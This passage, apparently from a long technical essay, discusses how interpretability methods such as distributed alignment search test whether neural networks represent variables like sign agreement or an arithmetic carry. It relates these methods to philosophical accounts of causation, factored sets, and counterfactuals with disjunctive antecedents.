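At 45° the direction is proportional to h1 + h2, and swapping it can destroy agreement but never create it. The four swaps that destroy agreement succeed only because the rule for y happens to count a product of exactly zero as disagreement. For example, giving the base (1, 1) the sum from the source (1, −1) results in the state (0, 0), which no input produces, and the network outputs y = 0.

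With two units, the only other choice is k = 2, which always gives the right y but also transfers z. Replacing h2 with the product s = h1·h2 avoids both problems, but it is not a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the same change of variables in a small logic circuit. They leave open whether it should count as an acceptable re-description, and suggest that the answer depends on what we want from a computational explanation.

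An average of 12 out of 16 can be misleading because it looks like a good but noisy alignment. *Bucketing the Good Apples* shows this with a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3" from three facts about its input. DAS found an early location that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The matches came mostly from inputs where "o1 and o2" was false, which makes the answer the same as o3. So a direction that tracked only o3 had appeared to track the whole answer.

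The paper's method sorts inputs into groups within which swaps work in both directions. For the same-sign network at 45°, it puts the two states where the signs agree in one group and the two where they differ in the other. IIA within each group is 100%, but no swap within a group is supposed to change y.

### Relations that trained networks store as directions

We built the same-sign network so that no rotation could isolate the relation. In some trained networks, a rotation can isolate a relation easily. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the matching task described earlier, which uses two pairs of objects. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects not seen in training. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment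 with groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73.

IIA was much lower in the later layers of the same network, at most 0.57 in the second and 0.50, which is chance, in the third. A plausible explanation is that the network had by then merged the two relations into its answer. Sameness began as a relation between parts of the input, became a direction, and then was no longer available separately.

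A subspace can also pass the test because it contains both related objects, just as swapping both units always gives the right y. To check, the team learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair and tested whether any part of it behaved like the identity of the first object. IIA was only 0.50 to 0.51, so the network seems to store the relation without the objects, although the second test is also linear and would miss identities stored nonlinearly.

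The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, which the team had fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS aligned both in BERT's ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for entailment split into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace was a "data structure", in the team's words, that held the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers worked out. The first IIA score was perfect in both experiments, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

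The researchers also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. IIA stayed low in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take these results as evidence that DAS cannot create entirely new behavior from random structure. The results also show that even a rotation can fit an algorithm to a network that has not learned the task, if the hidden state is large enough.

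Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, tested DAS on pretrained language models and several tasks. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. When the source differs from the base in both the correct position and the letters, swapping the position should give the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the answer letter should give the source's letter. On simple questions about the colors of objects, DAS in Llama 3.1 8B reached an IIA of 91% for the position and 100% for the letter in the best layers. Swapping the full hidden state reached 68% for the position.

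Results were weaker for the country, continent and language of a city. The best layers of the same model reached 64%, 83% and 70%, even though about half of those swaps should leave the output unchanged. *Bucketing the Good Apples* examined the language variable in Llama 3.1 8B with a version of DAS trained to leave a city's other attributes unchanged. IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. It was around 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but swaps within either group should not change the language anyway.

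DAS had the best results overall in MIB. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because it was the only method tested that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its features. When they instead picked units from an existing list to match the algorithm, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

### Carrying the one

The clearest failure in MIB was two-digit addition. The school method adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. The benchmark tests whether the carry is a variable in the network. Take 17 + 25 = 42 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base has a carry and the source has none, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

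Mueller and colleagues searched every layer at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. Half of their test pairs were random, and the other half kept the tens digits but changed the carry, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS had an average IIA of 54% across layers and 65% in the best layer, which they call "only faint signs of success". In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 31%, which they describe as chance. They suspect that tokenization explains the difference, because Llama reads a two-digit number as a single token and Gemma reads each digit separately.

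Even 65% is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap with no effect would score about 25%. Half the pairs are random and need a changed answer about half the time, while the other half always need one. A swap that copies the source's entire answer can do better. For the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71, the predicted answer is 82, which is also the correct answer to the source. If every pair in the second half is like this one, copying the whole answer would score about 50% without isolating the carry. Swapping the full hidden state reached 45% in Llama's best layer.

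Sutter and colleagues trained their own rotations for a single direction and also could not consistently align the carry. They report that Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these additions right, so poor arithmetic does not explain the failure.

### What a failed rotation leaves open

The result is evidence against the claim that Llama computes a separate carry and keeps it in a subspace of the hidden state at one of the two positions tested. If that claim were true, a good search should have found the subspace. But the search may have missed it, since Mueller and colleagues did not try every training setting. In the same-sign network we can rule out a miss by checking every angle, but nobody can do that for a language model.

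The variable might also be outside the units we search. Suppose we give the same-sign network another layer with the units p = ReLU(h1 + h2) and q = ReLU(−h1 − h2). Their sum is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, so if y depends only on that sum, swapping it gives the right y in all 16 pairs. A search confined to h1 and h2 would miss this variable. The MIB baselines for addition covered the hidden states between layers but not the inner units of the MLPs, so they could have missed a carry that the network computes and uses only inside a single MLP.

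Mueller and colleagues offer two other explanations. The network may encode the carry nonlinearly, or it may have no carry variable. The same-sign network shows that the first is possible in principle, because its output depends entirely on whether the signs agree, yet no direction gets more than 12 of 16 swaps right. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on MIB, entries that used nonlinear functions improved substantially at finding causal variables. Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more expressive than a rotation to align the carry itself with the network. They argue that this alignment is spurious, but that the network could still encode a real carry nonlinearly.

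Under the second explanation, the network could still carry. It could store the sum of the ones digits as a single quantity and use it to set both the last digit of the answer and whether to add 1 to the tens. Swapping that quantity in the first example would bring over a sum of 7 and change 42 to 37, but the algorithm predicts 32. The test would fail even though the answer depends on whether the sum is at least 10. Such a network would have no separate variable for the carry. "There is a carry" would be a complex fact about the sum, that it is 10, or 11, or 12, and so on up to 18.

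## Whether a complex fact can be a cause

Suppose Llama does add this way and answers 17 + 25 with 42. We would naturally say that the tens digit is 4, and not 3, because the ones digits sum to at least 10. Taken literally, this means that a complex fact caused the output. Whether that can be true depends on what kind of thing a cause is.

### Events, facts and values

On one popular view, causes are events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a long dispute over when two descriptions refer to the same event. If an event is just a region of space and time, then a metal ball's spinning on a hotplate and its heating up are one event, although only the heating warms the surroundings. Donald Davidson proposed instead that events are the same exactly when they have the same causes and effects. Jaegwon Kim identified an event with a property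 or relation, the objects that have it, and the time when they have it. David Lewis identified an event with a class of regions, some in merely possible worlds, so the spinning and the heating are different events because either could occur without the other.

These theories disagree about the same-sign network. When h1 and h2 are both +1, their having the same sign occurs at the same place and time as their both being positive. If events are regions of space and time, these are one event. On Kim's view there can be two, because "have the same sign" and "are both positive" are different relations. Lewis can also count two, because the units could have had the same sign by both being negative.

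Jonathan Bennett and D. H. Mellor held that causes are facts. One reason to agree with them is that absences seem to be causes. If Anna's plant dies because she did not water it, it is hard to find an event that killed it, but it is a fact that she did not water it. Some philosophers reject the example. David Armstrong denied that omissions are part of "the real driving force in nature", and others say the cause was what Anna did instead, such as taking a stroll. But anyone who accepts the example accepts that a negative fact can be a cause, and it would be odd for them to deny that a disjunctive fact can be one.

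People who work with causal models, including Hitchcock, Woodward, Halpern and Pearl, usually take causes to be values of variables. Ned Hall has suggested that a variable is a family of incompatible propositions about some system at some time, and that its actual value corresponds to the true one. If he is right, and facts are true propositions, then the actual values of variables are facts, so this may be a version of the view that causes are facts.

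A variable adds a set of alternatives to a fact. Suppose a shop's security is so good that Susan will be arrested if she steals anything, and she steals a bike. Stealing the bike is one value of the variable "what Susan steals", where an alternative is stealing the canoe. It is also one value of "what Susan does to the bike", where an alternative is buying it. Stealing the bike instead of the canoe made no difference to her arrest, but stealing it instead of buying it did. When two units have the same sign, the natural alternative is that their signs differ, but neither h1 nor h2 has "same sign" and "different signs" as its values.

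### Conditions for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an actual cause, meaning a cause of something that happened on one particular occasion. They start from a causal model and a context, which is a setting of the exogenous variables. X = x is then an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions, where X can be one endogenous variable or several:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context.
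- **AC2.** We can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and choose new values x′ for X and w for W, so that:
  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false;
  - (b) setting X to x and W to w leaves φ true, even if we also return any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the familiar test of whether the effect would have been absent without the cause, except that we may first change some of the circumstances, W. This alone would count too many things as causes, so AC2(b) requires that the change in circumstances not break the process that led to φ. AC3 removes any part of the cause that contributes nothing.

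In a run of the same-sign network where both units are +1, y = 1. Setting h1 to −1 gives y = 0, so h1 = +1 is a cause of y = 1, and so is h2 = +1 by the same reasoning. AC3 rules out the conjunction "h1 = +1 and h2 = +1" as a cause because each half is already a cause on its own. Halpern and Pearl report that other researchers have proved that a cause under this definition is always a single primitive event. "The signs agree" is not a candidate because X = x must be a primitive event or a conjunction of them, and agreement is a disjunction.

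The effect φ, in contrast, can be any Boolean combination of primitive events. Suppose a unit g in an earlier layer determines the sign of h1. Then g = +1 can be a cause of both the signs' agreement and y = 1. The agreement seems to connect g = +1 to y = 1, but it cannot be an intermediate step between them because it cannot be a cause of anything.

### The fish doorbell

Giving the complex fact its own variable avoids the restriction. Let S be 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, and let the equation for the output be y = S. Then S = 1 is a primitive event, and it meets all three conditions for being a cause of y = 1. But adding a variable can also change whether events already in the model count as causes.

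Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, give an example from the Dutch city of Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public who see fish on the live stream can ring an online doorbell, and the lock operator can also watch the stream directly. The lock fails to open (LF = 1) if the electricity fails (EF = 1), or if the public and the operator both fail to act (PF = 1 and OF = 1):

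LF = EF or (PF and OF)

Suppose the electricity is out and nobody has rung the bell, but the operator is watching, so EF = 1, PF = 1 and OF = 0. To test whether PF = 1 is a cause of the lock's failure, we put EF and OF in W and set EF = 0 and OF = 1. The lock then fails if PF = 1 and opens if PF = 0. Both parts of AC2 hold, so the public's failure counts as a cause.

We can now add a variable for the conjunction, AF = PF and OF, which means that the alert as a whole fails, and write LF = EF or AF. Every combination of EF, PF and OF gives the same result as before, but PF = 1 is no longer a cause. If AF is in W, its value is fixed and PF cannot affect the lock. If AF is in Z, AC2(b) requires that the lock still fail when the electricity works and AF returns to its actual value, 0, but the lock would open in that case.

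The second verdict is more sensible, since the operator was at work and the public's failure made no difference that day. One might therefore blame the original definition rather than the choice of variables. Two later versions of the definition support this view. The "updated" version strengthens AC2(b) so that it must hold even if we change only some of the variables in W. If we restore the electricity and leave the operator watching, the lock opens, so PF = 1 is not a cause even in the smaller model. The "modified" version drops invented circumstances and lets us hold variables only at their actual values. For fault trees, which combine failures using only "and" and "or", Caltais and colleagues prove that this version's verdicts on the basic failures depend only on which combinations of them bring down the system, so adding a variable like AF cannot change those verdicts.

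That result does not apply to our network. We cannot express whether two signs agree using only "and" and "or", because changing h1 from −1 to +1 sometimes creates agreement and sometimes destroys it. The model of Suzy and Billy's rocks also needs a "not", since Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not. In models like these, extra variables can still matter under the modified definition.

Caltais and colleagues consider the dependence on intermediate variables desirable. On their reading, AF stands for something in the world that could go wrong by itself, for example because the modeler overlooked a way for the alert to fail. This gives a reasonable test for when to add a variable. If a later unit in a network holds the result of comparing h1 and h2, we can set that unit independently of both, so S belongs in the model. If the output is computed directly from h1 and h2, there is no such unit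 to set, and adding S does not remove the restriction.

### What the output depends on

The best argument for complex causes is that an output can depend on a complex fact and on nothing simpler. In the same-sign network, h1 = +1 is a cause of y = 1 when h2 = +1, and a cause of y = 0 when h2 = −1. A list of such causes for every run would be accurate, but readers would have to work out the rule from it themselves. "The signs agree" states the rule directly, as "red" does in the example of the pecking bird.

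The restriction to primitive events is also less principled than it looks, because which facts are primitive depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a variable records whether Anna gives her plant 0, 1, 2 or 3 cups of water. The plant needs at least two cups, and it dies because she gives it fewer. In this model, that cause is the disjunction "0 or 1". If the variable instead records only whether she gives at least two cups, the same fact is primitive, even though nothing about Anna or the plant has changed.

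The objection that complex facts have no effects of their own seems right about a single run. The two units' particular values are enough to produce the output, and once h1 and h2 are both +1, nothing more has to happen for their signs to agree. But interpretability researchers mostly want to know what a network does across many inputs, and a list of particular values doesn't answer that question, even if every value is correct.

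A more serious problem is the number of complex facts. Ten units with two values each have 1,024 joint states, and every set of those states corresponds to a complex fact, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ complex facts. Most of these sets are arbitrary, and some of the arbitrary ones create problems for the test of causation itself.

### Headaches, apples and painkillers

In *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) argues that Woodward's theory of causation breaks down if models can contain any disjunctive variable. According to Woodward, X is causally relevant to Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while we hold fixed all variables that are not on the path from X to Y. To count as an intervention on X with respect to Y, an action I has to

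1. be causally relevant to X;
2. not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
3. not be correlated, for any reason, with another cause of Y that bypasses X;
4. override the other causes of X.

The third condition excludes ordinary confounding. To find out whether someone's headache (H) causes their rash (R), we might cure the headache with a painkiller (I) and see whether the rash changes. If the patient is allergic to apples, we should not give them the painkiller with apple juice, because the juice could affect the rash regardless of the headache.

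Now let A mean that the patient consumes apples or apple products, and define a variable D that is 1 if "A or not I" is true, so it is 0 only for someone who has taken the painkiller and had no apples. The argument then runs as follows:

- **Premise 1.** Any disjunctive variable, including D, can be a variable in a causal model.
- **Premise 2.** D is causally relevant to the rash, because some intervention on D changes it. Apple juice changes D from 0 to 1 and brings on a rash.
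- **Premise 3.** This effect on the rash does not go through the headache.
- **Premise 4.** Taking the painkiller is correlated with D, because "not I" is part of D's definition.
- **First conclusion.** By condition 3, giving the painkiller is not an intervention on the headache with respect to the rash.
- **Premise 5.** We can build a variable like D from any other proposed intervention in the same way.
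- **Second conclusion.** No intervention on the headache exists, so the headache is not causally relevant to the rash, whatever the medical facts are.

The same construction works for any X and Y as long as Y has some other cause. In the second premise, Hoffmann-Kolss mistakenly assumes that the patient has not yet taken a painkiller, in which case D is already 1 and the juice does not change it. The step works if the patient has taken one, and the argument still holds because a single successful intervention is enough for causal relevance.

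Hoffmann-Kolss argues that making condition 3 ignore correlations that come purely from definitions would make things worse. Suppose a patient with a headache and no rash has had neither painkillers nor apples, so D = 1. We give the painkiller and the headache goes away. The test requires us to hold D fixed, and the only way to keep it at 1 is to feed the patient apples. The rash then appears, and we conclude that the headache is causally relevant to the rash even if the two are unrelated.

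Banning all disjunctive variables would be too strict, because A is itself disjunctive. It covers apples, apple juice, apple pie and dishes nobody has invented yet, and a doctor has good reason to control for all of them together. Hoffmann-Kolss proposes a narrower restriction based on causal powers, which are what a property enables its bearer to do under given conditions. An intervention has to be independent of a disjunctive variable only if all the alternatives in the disjunction share at least one causal power relevant to the effect. All apple products can give an allergic person a rash, so the intervention has to be independent of A. Eating an apple and not taking a painkiller have no relevant power in common, so it doesn't have to be independent of D.

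By this standard, whether two units agree in sign is a respectable variable for some outputs but not others. Agreement matters for y, because y equals 1 both when the two units are positive and when they are negative. Those two cases have opposite effects on the other output, z, which is 1 only if h1 is positive, so agreement does not matter for z. This seems like the right result, but we got it from the network's equations. In a trained network, the experiment is supposed to discover the causal powers of hidden states. The restriction also does little to keep explanations informative, because all the hidden states that lead a model to answer "yes" share the power to make it do so, however little else they have in common.

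Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables is a simpler remedy. Under this rule, a list that contains A and I may not also contain D. This blocks the argument without any theory of causal powers, provided that condition 3 refers only to variables on the chosen list. Hoffmann-Kolss does not claim that her solution is the only one. A drawback of the simpler rule is that it also forbids a list that contains h1, h2 and the fact that they agree.

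### Every partition is a variable

Another approach drops the chosen list and treats every way of describing the states as a variable. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it as an alternative to Pearl's method for inferring causal order from statistics. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) points out that Pearl's method needs someone to supply the variables as well as the statistics. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason well from the wrong variables.

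The starting point is a finite set of possible states. A partition divides the states into non-overlapping parts that together cover the whole set. It works like a question, with one part for each answer. The four states of the same-sign network, which we can write as ++, +−, −+ and −−, have 15 partitions. Three of them divide the states into two pairs:

- the sign of h1: {++, +−} and {−+, −−}
- the sign of h2: {++, −+} and {+−, −−}
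- whether the signs agree: {++, −−} and {+−, −+}

Nothing makes the third more complex than the other two. In the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says the underlying philosophy is that "there's nothing real about the variables beyond their information content".

The theory adds structure with a factorization, which is a set of partitions, called factors, that each have at least two parts. Choosing one part from each factor must always leave exactly one state that belongs to all the chosen parts. The signs of h1 and h2 form a factorization, because each pair of signs picks out one state. The sign of h1 and whether the two signs agree also form one. All three partitions together do not, because no state has h1 positive, h2 negative and the signs in agreement. The definition includes Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, but applies it only to the factors.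 The remaining partitions are still variables, and the theory can describe how they relate to the factors.

The history of a partition X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine which part of X a state is in. Two more definitions follow from it:

- X and Y are orthogonal if H(X) and H(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if H(X) is a subset of H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains something more.

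The table shows how the histories change with the factorization. Here s stands for whether the signs agree.

| Factors | H(h1) | H(h2) | H(s) | Which comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | {h1} | {h2} | {h1, h2} | s |
| h1 and s | {h1} | {h1, s} | {s} | h2 |
| h2 and s | {h2, s} | {h2} | {s} | h1 |

A fourth factorization has one factor, which separates all four states, and gives every variable in the table the same history. So whether "the signs agree" is a complex fact depends on the factorization, just as it depended on the list of variables in a causal model. The new claim is that data can help us choose a factorization. Larger cases have many more options. A set of 16 states, enough for four units with two values each, has 181,880,899,201 factorizations.

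### An order from two bits

What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem connects orthogonality to data. Suppose the factors are independent sources of randomness, so that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Then two partitions are orthogonal if and only if they are statistically independent for every choice of those probabilities. A similar result holds when we condition on a third partition. So if two variables are independent in a large sample, this is evidence that they are orthogonal, though the independence could be a coincidence of the particular probabilities.

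With only two correlated bits, Pearl's method cannot determine which comes first, because X might influence Y, Y might influence X, or something else might influence both. Garrabrant considers a further variable, V, for whether X differs from Y. Here is an invented example of the probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | How often X and Y differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 20% |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 20% |
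| How often X and Y differ | 10% | 37% | |

X and Y are clearly correlated. The chance that they differ is 20% whatever the value of X, but it depends on the value of Y, so X is independent of V and Y is not. We would see this if Y were a copy of X with random errors in one case out of five.

The proof that X comes before Y uses only histories:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
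2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in H(X) is in H(V). All of H(X) is therefore in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) is in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

The argument holds even if the true states are finer than the four we observe, because Garrabrant allows for hidden structure behind the data. Given a third bit and some facts about conditional independence, we can order the three bits with a similar but longer argument.

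The proof does not use the correlation between X and Y, but the correlation provides a check. If X varies at all, H(X) contains a factor that is also in H(Y), so X and Y should be correlated. Two independent tosses of fair coins fail this check. The first toss is independent of whether the tosses differ, but it is also independent of the second toss, so the inferred order would be spurious. If the second coin is even slightly biased, the first toss is no longer independent of whether the tosses differ.

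Other coincidences pass the check. If X and Y are each 1 exactly half the time, then V is independent of each, however strongly X and Y are correlated. The argument would then imply both that X comes before Y and that Y comes before X. Such coincidences are routine in interpretability because researchers often balance their datasets so that each label occurs equally often. In the interview with AXRP, Garrabrant acknowledges that the framework does not work well with special probabilities like one half.

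"Before" means only that one variable depends on some of the independent sources that another depends on. In this sense, a summary of a book's first chapter is before a summary of the whole book, even if someone else wrote the chapter summary years later. If we run the same-sign network on inputs with the probabilities in the table, with h1 as X and h2 as Y, the theory would put h1 before h2, although the two units are in the same layer and neither affects the other. It would also make "the signs agree" more basic than the sign of h2, although the output layer has to compute the agreement from both signs. The theory's order describes how the inputs vary, while the computation graph already gives us the order in which the network computes things.

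The theory also doesn't supply a procedure for editing a network. Garrabrant tells AXRP that one can view a factored set as a "theory of intervention", because it lets us imagine changing one factor and leaving the rest alone. This defines which changes count as separate, but not which activations to overwrite. If the factors are h1 and h2, for example, the instruction "make the signs agree" could be carried out by changing either sign.

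### Factored space models

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the more familiar language of random variables. Its main objection to causal graphs is that they cannot properly include a variable together with the parts that determine it. Let X be a list of quantities, Y their average, and Z the sum of Y and some independent noise. In a network, X could be the activations in a layer and Y their value along a direction. X adds no information about Z once we know Y, and Y adds none once we know X, because X determines Y. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that X and Y together give no information about Z, which is false. So no causal graph of the three variables represents all and only their independences.

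In a factored space model, Y is a derived variable, meaning a deterministic function of others, and it has a history like any other variable. The team's central theorem strengthens the fundamental theorem by showing that if independence holds for all choices of the factors' probabilities in some region, however small, it holds for every possible choice. A single distribution still can't rule out coincidence, but a few deliberate changes to how often different inputs occur would expose many of the coincidences described above.

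The new format preserves everything in an ordinary causal graph. Suppose X influences Y and both are 0 or 1. The corresponding model has three factors: the value of X, the value Y would have if X were 0, and the value Y would have if X were 1. X's history contains only the first factor and Y's contains all three, so X is strictly before Y. In general, one variable in a graph is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the model. The model can also describe variables that are not in the graph, such as whether X and Y are equal.

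### Compared with causal abstraction

Garrabrant and colleagues, like researchers working on causal abstraction, aim to relate detailed and simplified descriptions of the same system. They suggest that causal abstraction keeps the two descriptions in separate models because a single causal graph cannot hold both sets of variables, whereas a factored space can. They mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but do not develop it.

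| | Halpern and Pearl's definition | Causal abstraction | Factored spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes as given | A causal model and a context | A network, a proposed algorithm and a range of permitted alignments | A set of possible states and facts about which variables are independent |
| What may be a cause | A primitive event or a conjunction of them | A value of a variable in the algorithm, if it corresponds to part of the network under a permitted alignment | It has no definition of a cause, but any partition may come before another |
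| What evidence it needs | The model's equations and what actually happened | Outputs after interventions on many inputs | Statistics from many runs, with no interventions |

Causal abstraction could not decide between the lists (h1, h2) and (h1, s) for the same-sign network, but factored spaces offer a way to do so. With the probabilities in the table above, h1 and s are independent and h1 and h2 are not, so (h1, s) is the better list. If we choose new inputs on which h1 and h2 are independent and each is positive 30% of the time, (h1, h2) is the better list, even though the network's weights are the same. This method may help explain why training produced a certain representation, but it cannot determine which variables the network uses to compute its output.

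Only interventions can show which of two identical variables affects a network's output. Suppose a network computes the partial sum x + y in two places, and only one of them affects the output. Both copies divide the inputs in the same way, so they are the same variable in a factored space built from ordinary runs. Garrabrant accepts this, and says in the interview that if two variables are copies of each other, it makes little sense to ask which one a third variable depends on. But the question makes sense for a network, because we can swap each copy separately and only one of the swaps will change the output.

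## What it means to intervene on a complex fact

To test whether a fact about a hidden state affects the output, one has to make the fact true or false and see whether the output changes. This is simple for a primitive event, because "X = x" specifies a variable and the value to give it. But "the signs of h1 and h2 agree" doesn't specify which variable to change or what value to give it. If h1 is +1 and h2 is −1, one can make the signs agree by changing h1, changing h2, or replacing both with their values from a run where the signs agree. These changes can have different effects on the output.

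### Total cholesterol and obesity

Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol. LDL contributes to the buildup of plaque in arteries, while HDL helps to clear LDL away. Suppose a patient has 150 mg/dL of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a total of 200 if we ignore the other kinds. We could bring the total down to 180 by lowering LDL to 130, which should help the arteries, or by lowering HDL to 30, which should harm them. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, follow Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines in calling "set the total to 180" an ambiguous intervention. It amounts to a long disjunction, with one alternative for each pair of LDL and HDL levels that add up to 180, even though it looks like a primitive event.

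Whether obesity causes death is ambiguous in the same way, because exercise, surgery and illness can all reduce weight but affect lifespan differently. Pearl notes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele call such disjunctions "compound treatments". "Exercise at least 30 minutes daily" is another example, since it leaves open the kind of exercise and the exact amount.

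### Requiring every way to work

Philosophers and linguists know the problem from counterfactual conditionals, such as "if it had rained, they would have canceled the match". Their usual example is a firing squad. A captain gives a signal (C = 1), two soldiers fire (X = 1 and Y = 1), and the prisoner dies (D = 1). The equations are X = C, Y = C and D = max(X, Y). Would the prisoner have lived if the soldiers had not both fired? We could set X = 0, set Y = 0, or set both to 0, and the prisoner lives only if we set both to 0.

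*Interventionist Counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) extends causal models to such sentences. On this account, a conditional is true if its second half holds under every intervention that makes its first half true. For "A or B", these interventions are making A true, making B true, and making both true, even though one would be enough. "The prisoner would have lived" is false because he dies if we stop only one soldier, and "the prisoner would have died" is also false because he lives if we stop both.

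Briggs has to give up the principle that we can always replace the first half of a conditional with a logically equivalent sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives the general argument, which for the firing squad goes as follows:

1. If the captain had not signaled, the prisoner would have lived.
2. "The captain did not signal" is logically equivalent to "the captain did not signal and X fired, or the captain did not signal and X did not fire". So we can put the longer sentence in place of the shorter one.
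3. Each alternative in the longer sentence has to work. So if the captain had not signaled and X had fired anyway, the prisoner would have lived.

The conclusion is false, since X's shot would have killed the prisoner. Briggs rejects the second step, because we set only C to make the short sentence true but set both C and X to make the long one true. This seems right for experiments on networks. Setting h1 to +1 is a different experiment from setting h1 to +1 and h2 to each of its values in turn, even though the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

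A second consequence is that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", fails. Consider the sentence "if X had fired, then even if the captain had not signaled, the prisoner would have died". To evaluate it, we first set X to 1, which removes the equation X = C. When we then set C to 0, X still fires and the prisoner dies, so the sentence is true. X did in fact fire, so modus ponens would let us infer that the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signaled. That conclusion is false, because under the original equations neither soldier would have fired without the signal.

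The rule fails only when the second half of the conditional is itself a conditional. Philosophers still dispute the example, and *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals* (Fisher, 2017) offers one response. In networks, the rule fails because overwriting an activation with the value it already has changes nothing by itself, but prevents any change we then make in an earlier layer from reaching that activation.

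The account describes how people talk less well. Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion asked people about a light that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position, which is the same-sign network in another form. Both switches are up, so the light is on. Most people agreed that if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off. But most rejected, or called indeterminate, the claim that the light would be off if A and B were not both up. For Briggs, both sentences involve the same three interventions, and both are false because the light stays on if both switches are down. People seem to have read "A or B" as putting only one switch down at a time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the effect may depend on the exact wording.

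### Weighing the ways

One can also average over the interventions instead of requiring the outcome to follow from every one. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) uses Briggs's three interventions but gives more weight to those that disturb the model less. Each intervention's weight is inversely proportional to the number of dependencies between variables that it removes.

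The firing squad has five dependencies: X, Y and D each depend on C, and D also depends on X and on Y. Stopping one soldier removes one of them, because that soldier no longer depends on the captain. Stopping both removes three. The weights are therefore 3/7 for stopping X, 3/7 for stopping Y and 1/7 for stopping both. If the soldiers always obey, the probability that the prisoner would have lived is

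3/7 · 0 + 3/7 · 0 + 1/7 · 1 = 1/7

These weights depend on the list of variables. Suppose we add a variable for whether a bullet hits the prisoner, which depends on X and Y and determines D. Stopping one soldier still removes one dependency, but stopping both now removes four. The weights become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the answer falls from 1/7 to 1/9, although the events are the same.

Rosella and Sprenger also discuss "if A = B", where A and B are each 0 or 1. There are two ways to make this true, setting both variables to 1 or both to 0, and they get equal weight. In the same-sign network, "if the signs agreed, y would be 1" gets probability 1, while "if the signs agreed, z would be 1" gets ½. The second probability is ½ even for a run in which both units are already +1, because the two settings are weighted equally whatever the actual values are. It is hard to see why the actual values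 should matter so little when the signs already agree.

Pearl considers averages based on "imaging", David Lewis's method of moving probability from excluded possibilities to the most similar remaining ones. Pearl shows that this amounts to a stochastic policy, in which an agent observes everything the action cannot affect and then chooses a permitted action at random, in proportion to how often each ordinarily occurs in such circumstances. Suppose each soldier has an independent 10% chance of failing to fire after a signal. Since the captain has signaled, the policy stops X alone, Y alone or both in the ratio 9 : 9 : 1, and the prisoner lives in one case out of 19.

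Pearl warns against assuming this policy without evidence. Suppose taxi drivers in a town with three restaurants take 80% of visitors to the first and 10% to each of the others. If visitors told the driver to avoid the first, half would go to each of the other two, provided the ratio between those two stayed the same. But perhaps 10% of drivers always go to the third restaurant, while the rest go to the first eight times out of nine and otherwise to the second. These drivers produce the same overall percentages, yet with the first restaurant excluded, they would take 90% of visitors to the second. Because the original percentages do not determine the answer, Pearl thinks it is a useful warning that causal models give no answer for disjunctive actions. Someone who prefers imaging can fairly reply that an even split is the best available guess if we know nothing about the drivers, but it is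 still a guess rather than a measurement.

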